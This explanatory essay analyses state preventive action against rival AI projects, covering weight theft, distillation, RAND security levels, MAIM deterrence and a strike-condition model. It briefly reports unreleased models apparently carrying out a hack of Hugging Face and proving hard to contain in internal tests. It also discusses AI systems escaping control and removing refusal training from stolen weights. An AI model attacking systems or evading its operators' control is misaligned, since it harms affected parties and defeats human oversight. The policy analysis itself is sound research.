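# Preventive action against rival AI projects over fears of loss of control and misuse, and how model theft changes the case for it

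## Background: model theft, loss of control and preventive action

Preventive action against an AI project is force, sabotage or coercion that one state uses to try to stop another country's developers from finishing a system it fears. The state may fear that a rival with far better AI than its competitors could gain military and economic power they could not match. It may also fear that the system could cause harm across borders, because its operators lose control of it or someone uses it as a weapon. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) addressed both fears and proposed that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, a standoff they named mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

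Theft complicates the case for preventive action because the main product of an AI project is a computer file, and a spy who copies it has the product. A state therefore has to consider how long a rival's lead would last, if it fears the lead, or how many others would soon be running the system, if it fears the system itself.

### Model weights and how others get hold of them

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists almost entirely of numbers called weights. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* During training, the developer's computers process an enormous body of text and tasks, repeatedly making small changes to the weights until the model's output is good. The weights then stay fixed. To run the model, a computer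 turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights through multiplication and addition, and turns the result into new text.

Making the weights costs far more than using them. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 750 words. At that rate, the $78 million spent training GPT-4 would have bought nearly 12 trillion words of output from a stolen copy. These prices are old now, but the gap between them is the reason to steal weights. RAND listed only two other things a thief needs, which are computing power to run the model and the architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together. A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

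A thief who copies a model has the finished system but lacks most of the developer's other resources, starting with chips. The original developer may be running the same model on many thousands of chips at once, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a state's power to depend on how many chips it has as well as on how good its AI is. According to *Sharper* (2026), a digest from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), export controls have left China short of computing power. A Chinese agency that copied an American model would therefore be able to run fewer copies of it than the original developer.

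A thief who copies a model's weights also lacks the people who built it and most of what they know. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that this know-how is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. It can still leak, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen is sometimes enough.

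A stolen copy of a model stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer goes on to train a successor. It is debatable how much this should reassure the developer. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, argues that some internal models exist to automate AI research or produce training data, and that a thief could use them to develop the next generation.

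People can also obtain a model's abilities without stealing anything. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer can then no longer monitor all use, ban users or withdraw the model, and anyone with the weights can often undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. A thief gets the same freedoms, but a state that steals weights may keep its copy to itself, and the victim may never learn of the theft, whereas publication openly and permanently gives the model to everyone with enough hardware. In a leak, someone takes the weights without permission and they then become public. RAND's researchers counted at least one such irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two,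 citing cases at Meta and the French company Mistral.

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers do it openly with their own systems. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used it to pass reasoning skills from its large R1 model to smaller ones. CNAS uses the term "adversarial distillation" for cases where a developer gains unauthorised access to someone else's model and extracts its capabilities this way. RAND includes distillation in its list of attacks on weights, but this section treats it separately from theft because the results differ. Someone who distils a model needs a model of their own to train, the chips to train it on, and a way to put questions to the original. The result is an imitation, which may match the original on some tasks and not on others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation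 as a possible reason why Kimi K3 does so much worse at hacking than at other things. This is a guess, but a sensible one, because if the public versions of American models refuse most requests for attack code, their answers contain little of it to learn from. A thief with the weights could avoid this problem by removing the refusals, and could then distil the model into cheaper versions.

### Loss of control, misuse and preventive action

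Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that unreleased AI models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. This was a small case that fell well short of the full definition, because Hugging Face fended off the attack with some effort. Governments worry about an attack that nobody can stop.

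Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause serious harm, and the system may work exactly as they want. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, announced in 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its technology for a largely automated cyberattack. The worst case usually cited is a terrorist group using a model to help make a pathogen.

Loss of control and misuse can arise from the same project, but they call for different remedies. A developer could in principle solve the control problem completely by making its model do whatever its operator asked, but this would make the model more useful to a terrorist who stole it.

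A state that fears either outcome may consider acting before it happens. Strategists distinguish between pre-emptive and preventive action. Pre-emptive action responds to an attack or danger that a state believes is imminent, such as when a rival's forces are about to move. Preventive action is meant to stop a danger that the state expects later. Hendrycks and his co-authors give two examples of preventive thinking from the early nuclear age in which no attack was imminent. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

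Action against an AI project that is still in training nearly always falls on the preventive side, because the feared system does not exist yet. It takes three main forms:

- Sabotage, such as a covert cyberattack that degrades a training run without the developer noticing.
- Military strikes, for example on the data centres that hold the chips.
- Coercive demands, in which a state threatens one of the other two (or some other punishment) unless the rival halts the project or changes how it runs it.

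Striking a rival's data centre would be pre-emptive if a state had good evidence that the rival would launch an AI-directed attack on the state's power grid within days. Stealing the rival's weights is espionage, which is neither pre-emptive nor preventive, because the rival's project carries on as before.

The distinction matters because a state acting preventively has time to try alternatives, and because it has to rely on a forecast. The rival's project might fail, turn out to be harmless, or produce a model that several intelligence services soon copy.

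### How hard the weights are to steal

The likelihood of that last outcome depends on the developer's defences and on who is attacking them. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and catalogued 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from phishing to bribery to armed break-in. They also proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a lab can probably keep out.

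- SL1 stops amateurs and untargeted mass attacks.
- SL2 stops most professional hackers who are looking for an easy opportunity and will put in moderate effort.
- SL3 stops criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and disgruntled employees.
- SL4 stops most of the standard operations of leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, the sort that the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred times a year.
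- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

A lab at SL3 can therefore probably stop gangs from stealing its model, but probably not a determined great power. Anyone asking whether a model will be stolen has to say by whom, because a world where two governments hold a dangerous model is very different from one where every ransomware crew does.

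RAND's researchers judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 paper, sets out a first version of the requirements. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about this top end of the scale. Some thought the measures listed for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the second view is correct, theft by a great power can almost be taken for granted, and the victim can only make it slower and more expensive.

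### The competitors in late 2026

At the beginning of December 2026 American companies lead, with Chinese open-weight models some months behind. How many months depends on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took a general index of model ability and counted the days since a public closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. (The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.)

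Government testers have found wider gaps. In the spring, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In the summer, AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on hacking alone, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The release of Kimi K3 then undermined the estimate in Washington that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

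Kimi K3 compared less well with American models on hacking. UK AISI and CAISI (2026), in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, gave it a simulated break-in to a company network with 32 steps. It completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole break-in once in ten tries. On a separate set of 41 real browser flaws, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. These tests are probably more informative about the shared dangers of AI than a general index is, and the American lead on them was large.

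These figures compare only publicly available models, which do not include the strongest American ones. Anthropic restricts its Mythos line to vetted partners in fields like cybersecurity and the life sciences. In August the company disclosed an internal "Model 2" that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mills's more than two dozen sources described unreleased models at both Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones, and as difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Chinese labs may be holding models back as well, so outsiders cannot tell how far apart the two countries' best systems are.

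These hidden models could make theft more valuable. If the lag on Raschka's index held steady, a Chinese lab that stole today's best public American model would gain about three months compared with waiting for the best Chinese open-weight model to catch up. Stealing an internal model could gain it much more time, and the lab could not easily use distillation instead, because outsiders cannot query a model that the company keeps to itself. Rivals therefore have the most reason to steal internal models, which are also the ones their developers are having the most trouble controlling.

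A government that sees a rival's AI project pull ahead might want to bomb or sabotage it. It might also expect its own spies, or someone else's, to steal a copy of the model soon. If everyone expects this, it is unclear whether anyone would still want to attack the leading project.

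## Two reasons to stop a rival: its power and the shared danger

A state that expects spies to copy a rival's model may still want to attack the rival's project, depending on what it feared in the first place. It may have a relative-power motive, the fear that the project will succeed and leave it weaker than the rival. Or it may have a shared-danger motive, the fear that the project will go wrong, or that somebody will misuse the result, in a way that harms everyone, including the state itself.

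Writers on preventive action tend to mention the two fears together. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a great power that thinks its rival is close to superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything) may fear subjugation or what the superintelligence would do to humanity. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to respond to either fear with sabotage. Treating the two fears as one does little harm as long as a single attack would address both. It becomes a mistake when a state can steal its rival's model, because a stolen copy can restore the state's place in the balance of power but does not stop the rival's system from escaping control.

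At its most extreme, the relative-power motive is a fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define this as a state's ability to get its way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They think it far from clear that AI could provide such an advantage, partly because the leader would have to be nearly safe from retaliation. But governments may act on the fear anyway, and they would most fear the leader using its position to threaten their country's survival.

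### The equal-copy test

To separate the two motives, we can ask whether the state would still want the project stopped if it were certain to receive an equally useful copy of the finished system. That would mean getting the same model on the same day as its rival, with enough chips to run it on the same scale.

A state may want to stop even a careful rival because it fears the power the rival would gain over it. Suppose the United States is a year ahead of China, and its developers control their system well and keep it away from terrorists. China may still want to stop the project because it fears that the Americans will use the system to dominate it. If China were certain to get an equal copy, it would have little left to fear, and might even want the Americans to finish sooner.

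A reckless rival might have no lead. Its lab might be no better than anyone else's, but skip safety tests and give half-tested models unrestricted access to the internet. Neighbouring countries would gain nothing by stealing a copy of its model, because they already have systems just as good. They would still want the lab to stop because of the shared danger.

A reckless rival with a large lead is harder to classify, and it may be the most realistic case. Having a copy of the rival's model would remove a state's fear of domination but not its fear of disaster. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a superintelligence that the United States failed to control could disempower both countries, which would be no better for China than American dominance. China would therefore still want the project stopped after getting a copy, but perhaps not badly enough to risk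 a war. Because a yes-or-no answer would hide this difference, it is better to ask how much a state would risk to stop the project with and without a copy.

Some analysts cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) have warned that AI could make attacking much easier than defending. If it does, two states with equal copies could each ruin the other, so having a copy would reassure neither. Under the test, this is a shared danger, which seems right because the problem doesn't come from either state being ahead.

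Asking whether a government would drop its objections in exchange for a copy of the rival's model also helps expose hypocrisy. A government that dislikes a rival's success will find it more respectable to talk about the safety of humanity.

Whether the fear is of a rival's power or of a shared danger affects which peaceful remedies might work. A rival has its own interest in preventing a catastrophe that would hurt it too, but not in giving up a lead. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) modelled the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks) as a series of games. Root then added shared risks such as misuse and proliferation to the model, and concluded that they could create conditions for cooperation.

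### When action is worth its cost

Even a badly frightened state has to ask whether an attack would work and what it would cost. The strike condition puts these considerations into one inequality. Preventive action is worth its cost when

f(qR + PS) > C

where

- f is the chance that the action works,
- q is the chance that the rival would otherwise gain a lasting, decisive lead,
- R is the state's loss if that happens,
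- P is the chance that the project would otherwise cause a shared catastrophe,
- S is the state's loss from the catastrophe, and
- C is the cost of acting, including the risk of escalation.

The inequality comes from comparing two expected losses. If a state does nothing, its expected loss is qR + PS. If it acts, it loses C for certain but has a chance f of removing both dangers, so its expected loss is (1 − f)(qR + PS) + C. Acting gives the smaller expected loss exactly when f(qR + PS) is greater than C.

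Adding qR to PS assumes that the outcomes overlap little, which is true for loss of control. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe that a decisive advantage requires somebody to remain in control of the leading systems. A state that loses control of its AI can't use it to dominate others. Recklessness therefore raises P and somewhat lowers q.

The inequality closely resembles a framework from work on AI and war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), sets out variables that shape the risk of preventive war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four main ones from the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Two of them, the effectiveness and the cost of the available strategies, correspond to f and C. The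 third, the expected shift in the balance of power, corresponds to q and R. The fourth, how inevitable leaders think a conflict with the rival is, also affects R, since a rival's lead harms a state less if the rival is unlikely to exploit it. None of the four covers a catastrophe that would hurt both sides, so the inequality adds the term PS.

For illustration only, let f = 0.6, R = 100, S = 200, P = 0.02 and C = 10. The state regards a shared catastrophe as twice as bad as domination by its rival, but thinks it unlikely. C is much smaller than either loss but still substantial, since it equals the expected loss from a 5% chance of a war as bad as the catastrophe.

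Suppose first that the state puts q at 0.30. The expected loss from the rival's power is 0.30 × 100 = 30, and the expected loss from catastrophe is 0.02 × 200 = 4. Acting would remove 60% of the total, a gain of 0.6 × 34 = 20.4. This is about twice the loss that acting would itself cause, so the state does better to act.

Now suppose that the state comes to expect theft of the rival's model, which cuts q to 0.05, and that nothing else changes. The expected loss from the rival's power falls to 5, the total falls to 9, and the gain from acting is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. Action no longer pays. (The example holds P fixed, although theft would probably change it by putting the system in more hands.)

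The state switches from attacking to waiting when q falls below about 0.127. For q to fall that far from 0.30, the state would have to believe that theft would prevent nearly six in ten of the decisive leads the rival might otherwise gain. The fall to 0.05 assumes that theft would prevent five in six, which would be hard for a spy agency to achieve.

The starting point of 0.30 is also high. Patell and Guest note that a rival government may doubt whether AI can provide a decisive advantage and whether the United States is on course to get one. A government that put the first at 60% would have to put the second at 50% to reach 0.30. A government with stronger doubts might never have considered an attack, whatever it thought of its rival's security.

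Theft could also change which method a state chooses. In the example, an action with the same chance of success would still be worthwhile after the fall in q if its cost were below 5.4. A state might therefore reject missile strikes but still consider covert sabotage, if the sabotage had a low enough cost and worked well enough.

To apply the equal-copy test numerically, a state that is certain of an equal copy can set q to zero in the inequality and calculate what remains. The table shows the results for the three rivals described earlier, with P = 0.02 for the careful rival and P = 0.10 for the reckless ones. The cost of acting is 10 throughout, and the other figures are as before.

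| Rival | q | P | Gain from acting | Gain if certain of an equal copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, large lead | 0.30 | 0.02 | 20.4 | 2.4 |
| Reckless, no lead | 0 | 0.10 | 12 | 12 |
| Reckless, large lead | 0.30 | 0.10 | 30 | 12 |

With these figures, the copy would prevent an attack on the careful rival but not on either of the reckless ones. The reckless leader's q is probably too high, because that leader might lose control of its system before it could dominate anyone.

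### Why expected theft might calm a state that fears its rival's power

The fall in q from 0.30 to 0.05 was simply an assumption. The argument for expecting a fall of this kind goes as follows:

1. A state with the relative-power motive fears a large and lasting lead, and not merely that its rival will have a powerful system.
2. The state's spies will be able to copy the rival's best models, and to go on copying them as they improve.
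3. With the copies, the state can stay close enough behind that the rival cannot dominate it.
4. An attack would therefore gain the state little in relative power, and would still carry the full risk of escalation.

Delaney reaches this conclusion while discussing why China might not sabotage American AI projects. If China can still steal weights deep into an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems do AI research and each generation quickly produces a better one), the United States may never gain a large lead, and China would have no need to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum provide much of the support for the premises. They treat theft and sabotage as separate obstacles to a decisive lead, but in Delaney's version the prospect of theft makes sabotage less necessary.

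The claim that states fear the size of a lead depends on how AI progress turns into power. If there were a decisive threshold, the first state to cross it would dominate all those still below it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it at least as plausible that no single step is decisive. For example, a state whose AI has reached level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Delaney also rejects the idea that reaching superintelligence a week early would be decisive. If they are right, a state that steals a rival's model wouldn't have to catch up fully to avoid being dominated.

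The motive for preventive attack also depends on how long leaders expect a rival's lead to last. In the passage that Clark quotes, the RAND researchers judge an attack most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the advantages of being first to last. Clark adds that the risk falls if AI spreads through the economy and the armed forces slowly enough for states to feel they have time to catch up. Patell and Guest similarly argue that a government needs less reassurance if it expects an American advantage to be temporary, because it has to trust American promises only until the situation changes.

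A leader could turn a short lead into a long one by using it quickly. Delaney notes that a state far enough ahead might interfere with its adversaries' AI development, and a state that expected theft to erase its lead within six months would have a reason to hurry. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived, but they warn that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. The prospect of theft therefore weakens the case for attacking the leader only if the theft would come soon enough and the state considering the attack is confident that it will.

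Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base the premise about spies on RAND's security levels. They wrote in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and that a few months of quick fixes would not get them to level 4 or 5. This makes a successful theft by a major power quite likely, but a single theft is not enough for the calming effect. In an intelligence explosion, a stolen copy could be badly out of date within months, so the thief would need lasting access or the ability to break in repeatedly. If the developer found and closed the security hole, q would rise again, possibly when the developer's lead was growing fastest.

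It also matters who steals the model. If Russia copied the leading American model and China did not, the United States would no longer have a monopoly, but China would be behind two rivals instead of one. The two rivals might balance each other, which would reassure China somewhat, but much less than having its own copy would.

Theft can make the follower less inclined to strike, but it may have the opposite effect on the leader. Burdette and Demelash found the probability of war over AGI low, but thought a preventive attack more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. A follower who steals the leader's model threatens such a monopoly. The leader might then consider attacking the data centres where the follower meant to run its copy. In the strike condition, the leader's q would be the chance that the follower overtakes it.

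### The thief who is short of chips

The premise that a thief can stay close behind is the most doubtful, because a thief needs chips to run the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves add the condition that the thief must be skilled enough to use and improve the model. The stolen model might supply some of the missing expertise, but it could not supply missing chips, at least not quickly.

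Delaney objects to the argument from theft that China, with less computing power, might be unable to compete even if it had the same models as the United States. Export controls only partly explain China's shortage of computing power. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan added that Chinese chips are weaker and harder to get, and that Chinese AI companies have far less capital than their American competitors. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper that argues for keeping the United States ahead, describes computer chips as the most important ingredient for developing AI.

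The thief's shortage of chips matters most if AI systems do the research. Suppose the leader has ten times as many chips as the thief. On the day after the theft both have the same model, but the leader can run ten times as many copies of it to do research and has ten times the computing power for their experiments. The leader will probably build the next model sooner, and the thief will have to steal that one too. This makes the thief less of an independent rival, because its project depends on access that the leader may cut off.

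In the illustrative example, whether an attack is worthwhile depends on how often a successful theft would prevent a decisive lead. Suppose that spies have an 80% chance of getting the model and keeping their access. If every successful theft prevented a decisive lead, q would fall from 0.30 to 0.06, and the gain from an attack would be 6, below its cost of 10. If a chip shortage meant that only half of the successful thefts prevented such a lead, q would fall only to 0.18, and the gain would be 13.2, still above the cost.

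But a state that stays behind may still be able to defend itself. With a tenth of the leader's chips and an equally good model, it could use the model to find holes in its own networks, for instance, and to plan its defence. It might also have nuclear weapons. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable a whole nuclear arsenal, and thinks that dozens of warheads might survive. A state that steals a model and needs only to protect its ability to retaliate may need far fewer chips than one that wants to win the race.

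Chinese developers have also found ways to do more with the chips they have. Chan describes their heavy use of "mixture-of-experts" designs, in which a model uses only some of its weights for each piece of text and so needs less computation. Distillation also helps because, as CNAS (2026) points out, American computers produce the training data, which leaves the Chinese developer's own chips free for other work. Once one Chinese company has absorbed the gains, others can distil them from its model. The American lead therefore shrinks somewhat even without any theft of weights, so a state's estimate of q should be lower from the start.

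The objection about chips therefore weakens the argument from theft without defeating it, and the size of the effect depends on how fast AI improves. If AI improves slowly, states can catch up by ordinary means and have little reason to consider war over a lead. If it improves extremely fast, a stolen model is outdated within weeks and the side with more chips extends its lead. The expectation of theft probably reassures a rival most between these extremes, when a lead would take a year or two to become decisive and stealing a model every few months could prevent that.

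## The proposal for mutual sabotage and its critics

A state that cannot keep up with a rival by stealing its models may turn to sabotage instead. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that great powers would do so, and they hoped the threat would lead to a stable form of deterrence, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, no government would try to gain sole control of superintelligence, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

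### The two legs of the argument

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to disable a rival's AI project when it gets close to superintelligence, without waiting to see whether the rival can control the system. They reason that other states' survival is at stake either way, because the rival will have a weapon that nobody can resist if it keeps control, and the system may destroy everyone if it doesn't.

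A government that accepts this argument doesn't have to predict whether the rival's engineers are competent. The part of the argument about dominance depends on a lead, because it concerns relative power, but the part about loss of control doesn't, because that danger is shared. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, name theft as one reason a large lead might never appear. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments under their article agreed that a state is in danger from the gap between its AI and its rival's, whatever level the rival has reached, but added that a gap of a few months could still be a very large gap in ability if progress were fast enough.

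In the strike condition, the term qR represents the dominance part of the argument and PS represents the loss-of-control part. If a state expects to steal a good enough copy of the rival's model, qR shrinks and the "either way" argument no longer holds. The state then has to estimate how likely the rival is to lose control, which was unnecessary under the original argument.

Both parts of the argument apply most strongly to what Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. A developer with thousands of AI systems doing research at machine speed could turn a small lead into a huge one. It would also let AI systems design their successors with hardly any human oversight. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore expect even the developer's allies to be alarmed. Allies may have little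 reason to fear conquest, but an escaped system would threaten them too.

### From espionage to wider hostilities

Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange the possible responses as a ladder that starts with espionage, through which a state learns what its rival is building. The next step is covert sabotage that makes the project fail or perform badly without an obvious attack. Open cyberattacks come after that, followed by physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities that threaten things unconnected with AI. Delaney, who also lists killing leading researchers and using nuclear weapons, thinks China is much less likely to take the more extreme steps.

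The ladder gives the rival a chance to back down before anyone fires a missile, and it lets the sabotaging state find out whether milder measures are enough. The paper proposes the threat as a deterrent and does not advocate attacks. It recommends that governments discuss in advance what would provoke each step.

One rung is the theft of the rival's model weights. The reader who defended MAIM thought theft was arguably a maiming attack (MAIM's term for an attack on a rival's AI project), since it narrows the gap between the two states. That reasoning makes sense for a state that fears domination, and theft is much less violent than the higher rungs. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If so, the prospect of theft might prevent a war.

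Theft does not reduce the risk of losing control, however, and it works against the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The paper calls it implausible that a developer could keep a superpower out, so it does not assume that every model will stay where it was made. A lab could in principle have security that only great powers could breach, roughly RAND's SL4. But each government that stole the model would then have to guard its own copy equally well.

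MAIM works only while projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening AI development so drastically that rivals see it as an escalation. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race might not want labs to reach SL5, because it would make it harder for rivals to monitor each other's projects and carry out cyberattacks. The weaknesses that let a rival watch or sabotage a project will often also let the rival copy the weights.

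### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and his co-authors call MAIM the default, meaning that states already have the motive and the ability to cripple each other's AI projects. They also think states should preserve this arrangement and make it more stable. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper doesn't clearly separate the prediction from the recommendation. The reader who defended MAIM conceded that the paper could have been clearer. The distinction matters because someone might expect mutual sabotage but think it would be a disaster, or welcome it but doubt it will happen.

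In a later essay, Delaney broke the prediction into three premises and gave a rough probability for each:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything similar (about 70%).
2. If China expects this, it will take action against American AI projects that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
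3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Delaney describes this as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, but the figure looks too low for that. The premise about Chinese action already includes a six-month delay, so the chance of such a delay should be at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, whether or not the United States then stops racing. The 25% fits the chance that the attacks cause that delay and the United States also stops racing. It isn't the probability of a war, or of sabotage in general, which would include a cyberattack that delayed an American lab by only two weeks.

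These figures are one researcher's judgements, and Delaney does not give separate estimates for the two parts of the argument or for the effect of theft. If China became so confident of stealing American models that the chance of an attack fell from 60% to 30%, the combined probability would drop to about 13%.

The figure also leaves open whether MAIM would be good. Delaney compares three outcomes: MAIM leads to nuclear war, MAIM leads to a negotiated joint slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead. Which of these risks to prefer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would improve the chance of making superintelligence safe, and how one values a future shared with China compared with one the United States dominates. People have a strong reason to want the slowdown, even at some risk of war, if they think the control problem is nearly impossible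 to solve in a hurry, but little reason to run that risk if they think the problem is easy, unless they also object to American dominance.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work, including that an attack would be unmistakable, the attacker would be known and the retaliatory force would probably survive. They argue that MAIM clearly lacks most of these and may lack the rest. For example, it isn't clear which advance in AI would justify a response, and an attack carried out with AI might be hard to trace.

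Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM, unlike MAD, does not depend on retaliation. A state sabotages its rival's project before completion instead of responding to an attack that has already begun, and the sabotage works whether or not anyone learns who did it. They call this pre-emption, although most of it would be preventive, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

This answers the point about attribution well, but creates a difficulty elsewhere in their case. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that if other communication fails, early acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. For that, the rival has to know that it was sabotaged, by whom and over what, so the sabotage that carries the least risk of escalation is also the worst way to send the message. A developer whose training run mysteriously fails, for example, may just fix what looks like a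 bug and start again.

A model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the difference between the two kinds of standoff more precise. In the nuclear case, let V be the prize for a successful first strike, π the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the upfront cost of acting. If waiting leaves things as they are, with a value of zero, a first strike pays only when

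πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0

or, rearranged, when V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

In an example with invented numbers, D is 1,000 and I is 10. To justify an attack, the prize has to be worth more than 1,020 if the attacker has an even chance of destroying the arsenal, and more than 9,100 if the chance is only one in ten. Secure nuclear forces keep this chance, π, low, so each side prefers to wait.

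Waiting is much less attractive in the model's race to AGI, because the follower can lose everything whether the leader succeeds or fails. If the leader succeeds and keeps control, it dominates the follower completely, and the follower has no second strike to prevent this. If the leader fails to align its system (to make it pursue the goals its developers intend), the resulting disaster ruins the follower too. But complete domination is an extreme assumption. A follower with a stolen AI model or a surviving nuclear arsenal would still have some leverage if the leader succeeded, although neither would help much if the leader's system escaped control.

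Mazarr thinks MAIM copies the wrong part of the Cold War, because peace came from each side's knowledge that it could not get away with a first strike, and MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent. Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would harden and disperse their AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

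These proposals deal more directly with the fear of attack than with loss of control, though Mazarr also includes wider preparations, such as protecting critical infrastructure and improving AI alignment. Computing infrastructure that a foreign power can't disable may also be harder for anyone to shut down if the system running on it escapes.

### Finding a line that a rival can see

The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, early critics of MAIM, objected that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), develops this objection in the most detail. Abecassis argues that a red line is usable only if the rival cannot do what the other side fears without crossing it, the other side can detect the crossing, and both sides can be told clearly where the line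 is.

Hendrycks has offered the intelligence recursion as a red line. Abecassis thinks this leaves almost no margin for error, because a recursion might reach superintelligence before anyone could respond. It is also hard to tell when a recursion has begun, because AI already does part of AI research and its share can rise gradually without ever giving a rival a clear reason to act. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, also has problems. A model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Its developers often can't predict how good it will be or how much they will improve it after training, and a foreign government would have to judge all this from the outside.

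The plan for monitoring rival projects more closely also looks circular to Abecassis. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state's threat to punish a rival for crossing a line is credible only if the state can detect the violation, which may require those inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of NATO countries, which might shoot down Russian aircraft in circumstances that nobody has fully specified. Russia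 is probably more cautious than it would be if it knew that they wouldn't.

Ambiguity can deter, but these examples only partly answer the objection. Everyone can see when a power grid goes dark, and radar can detect an aircraft. Both sides may be unsure how the victim will respond, but they can largely agree on what happened. With AI research, the event itself may be invisible from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a state could miss the signs that a rival is about to dominate it, or could mistake ordinary work for a threat and attack needlessly.

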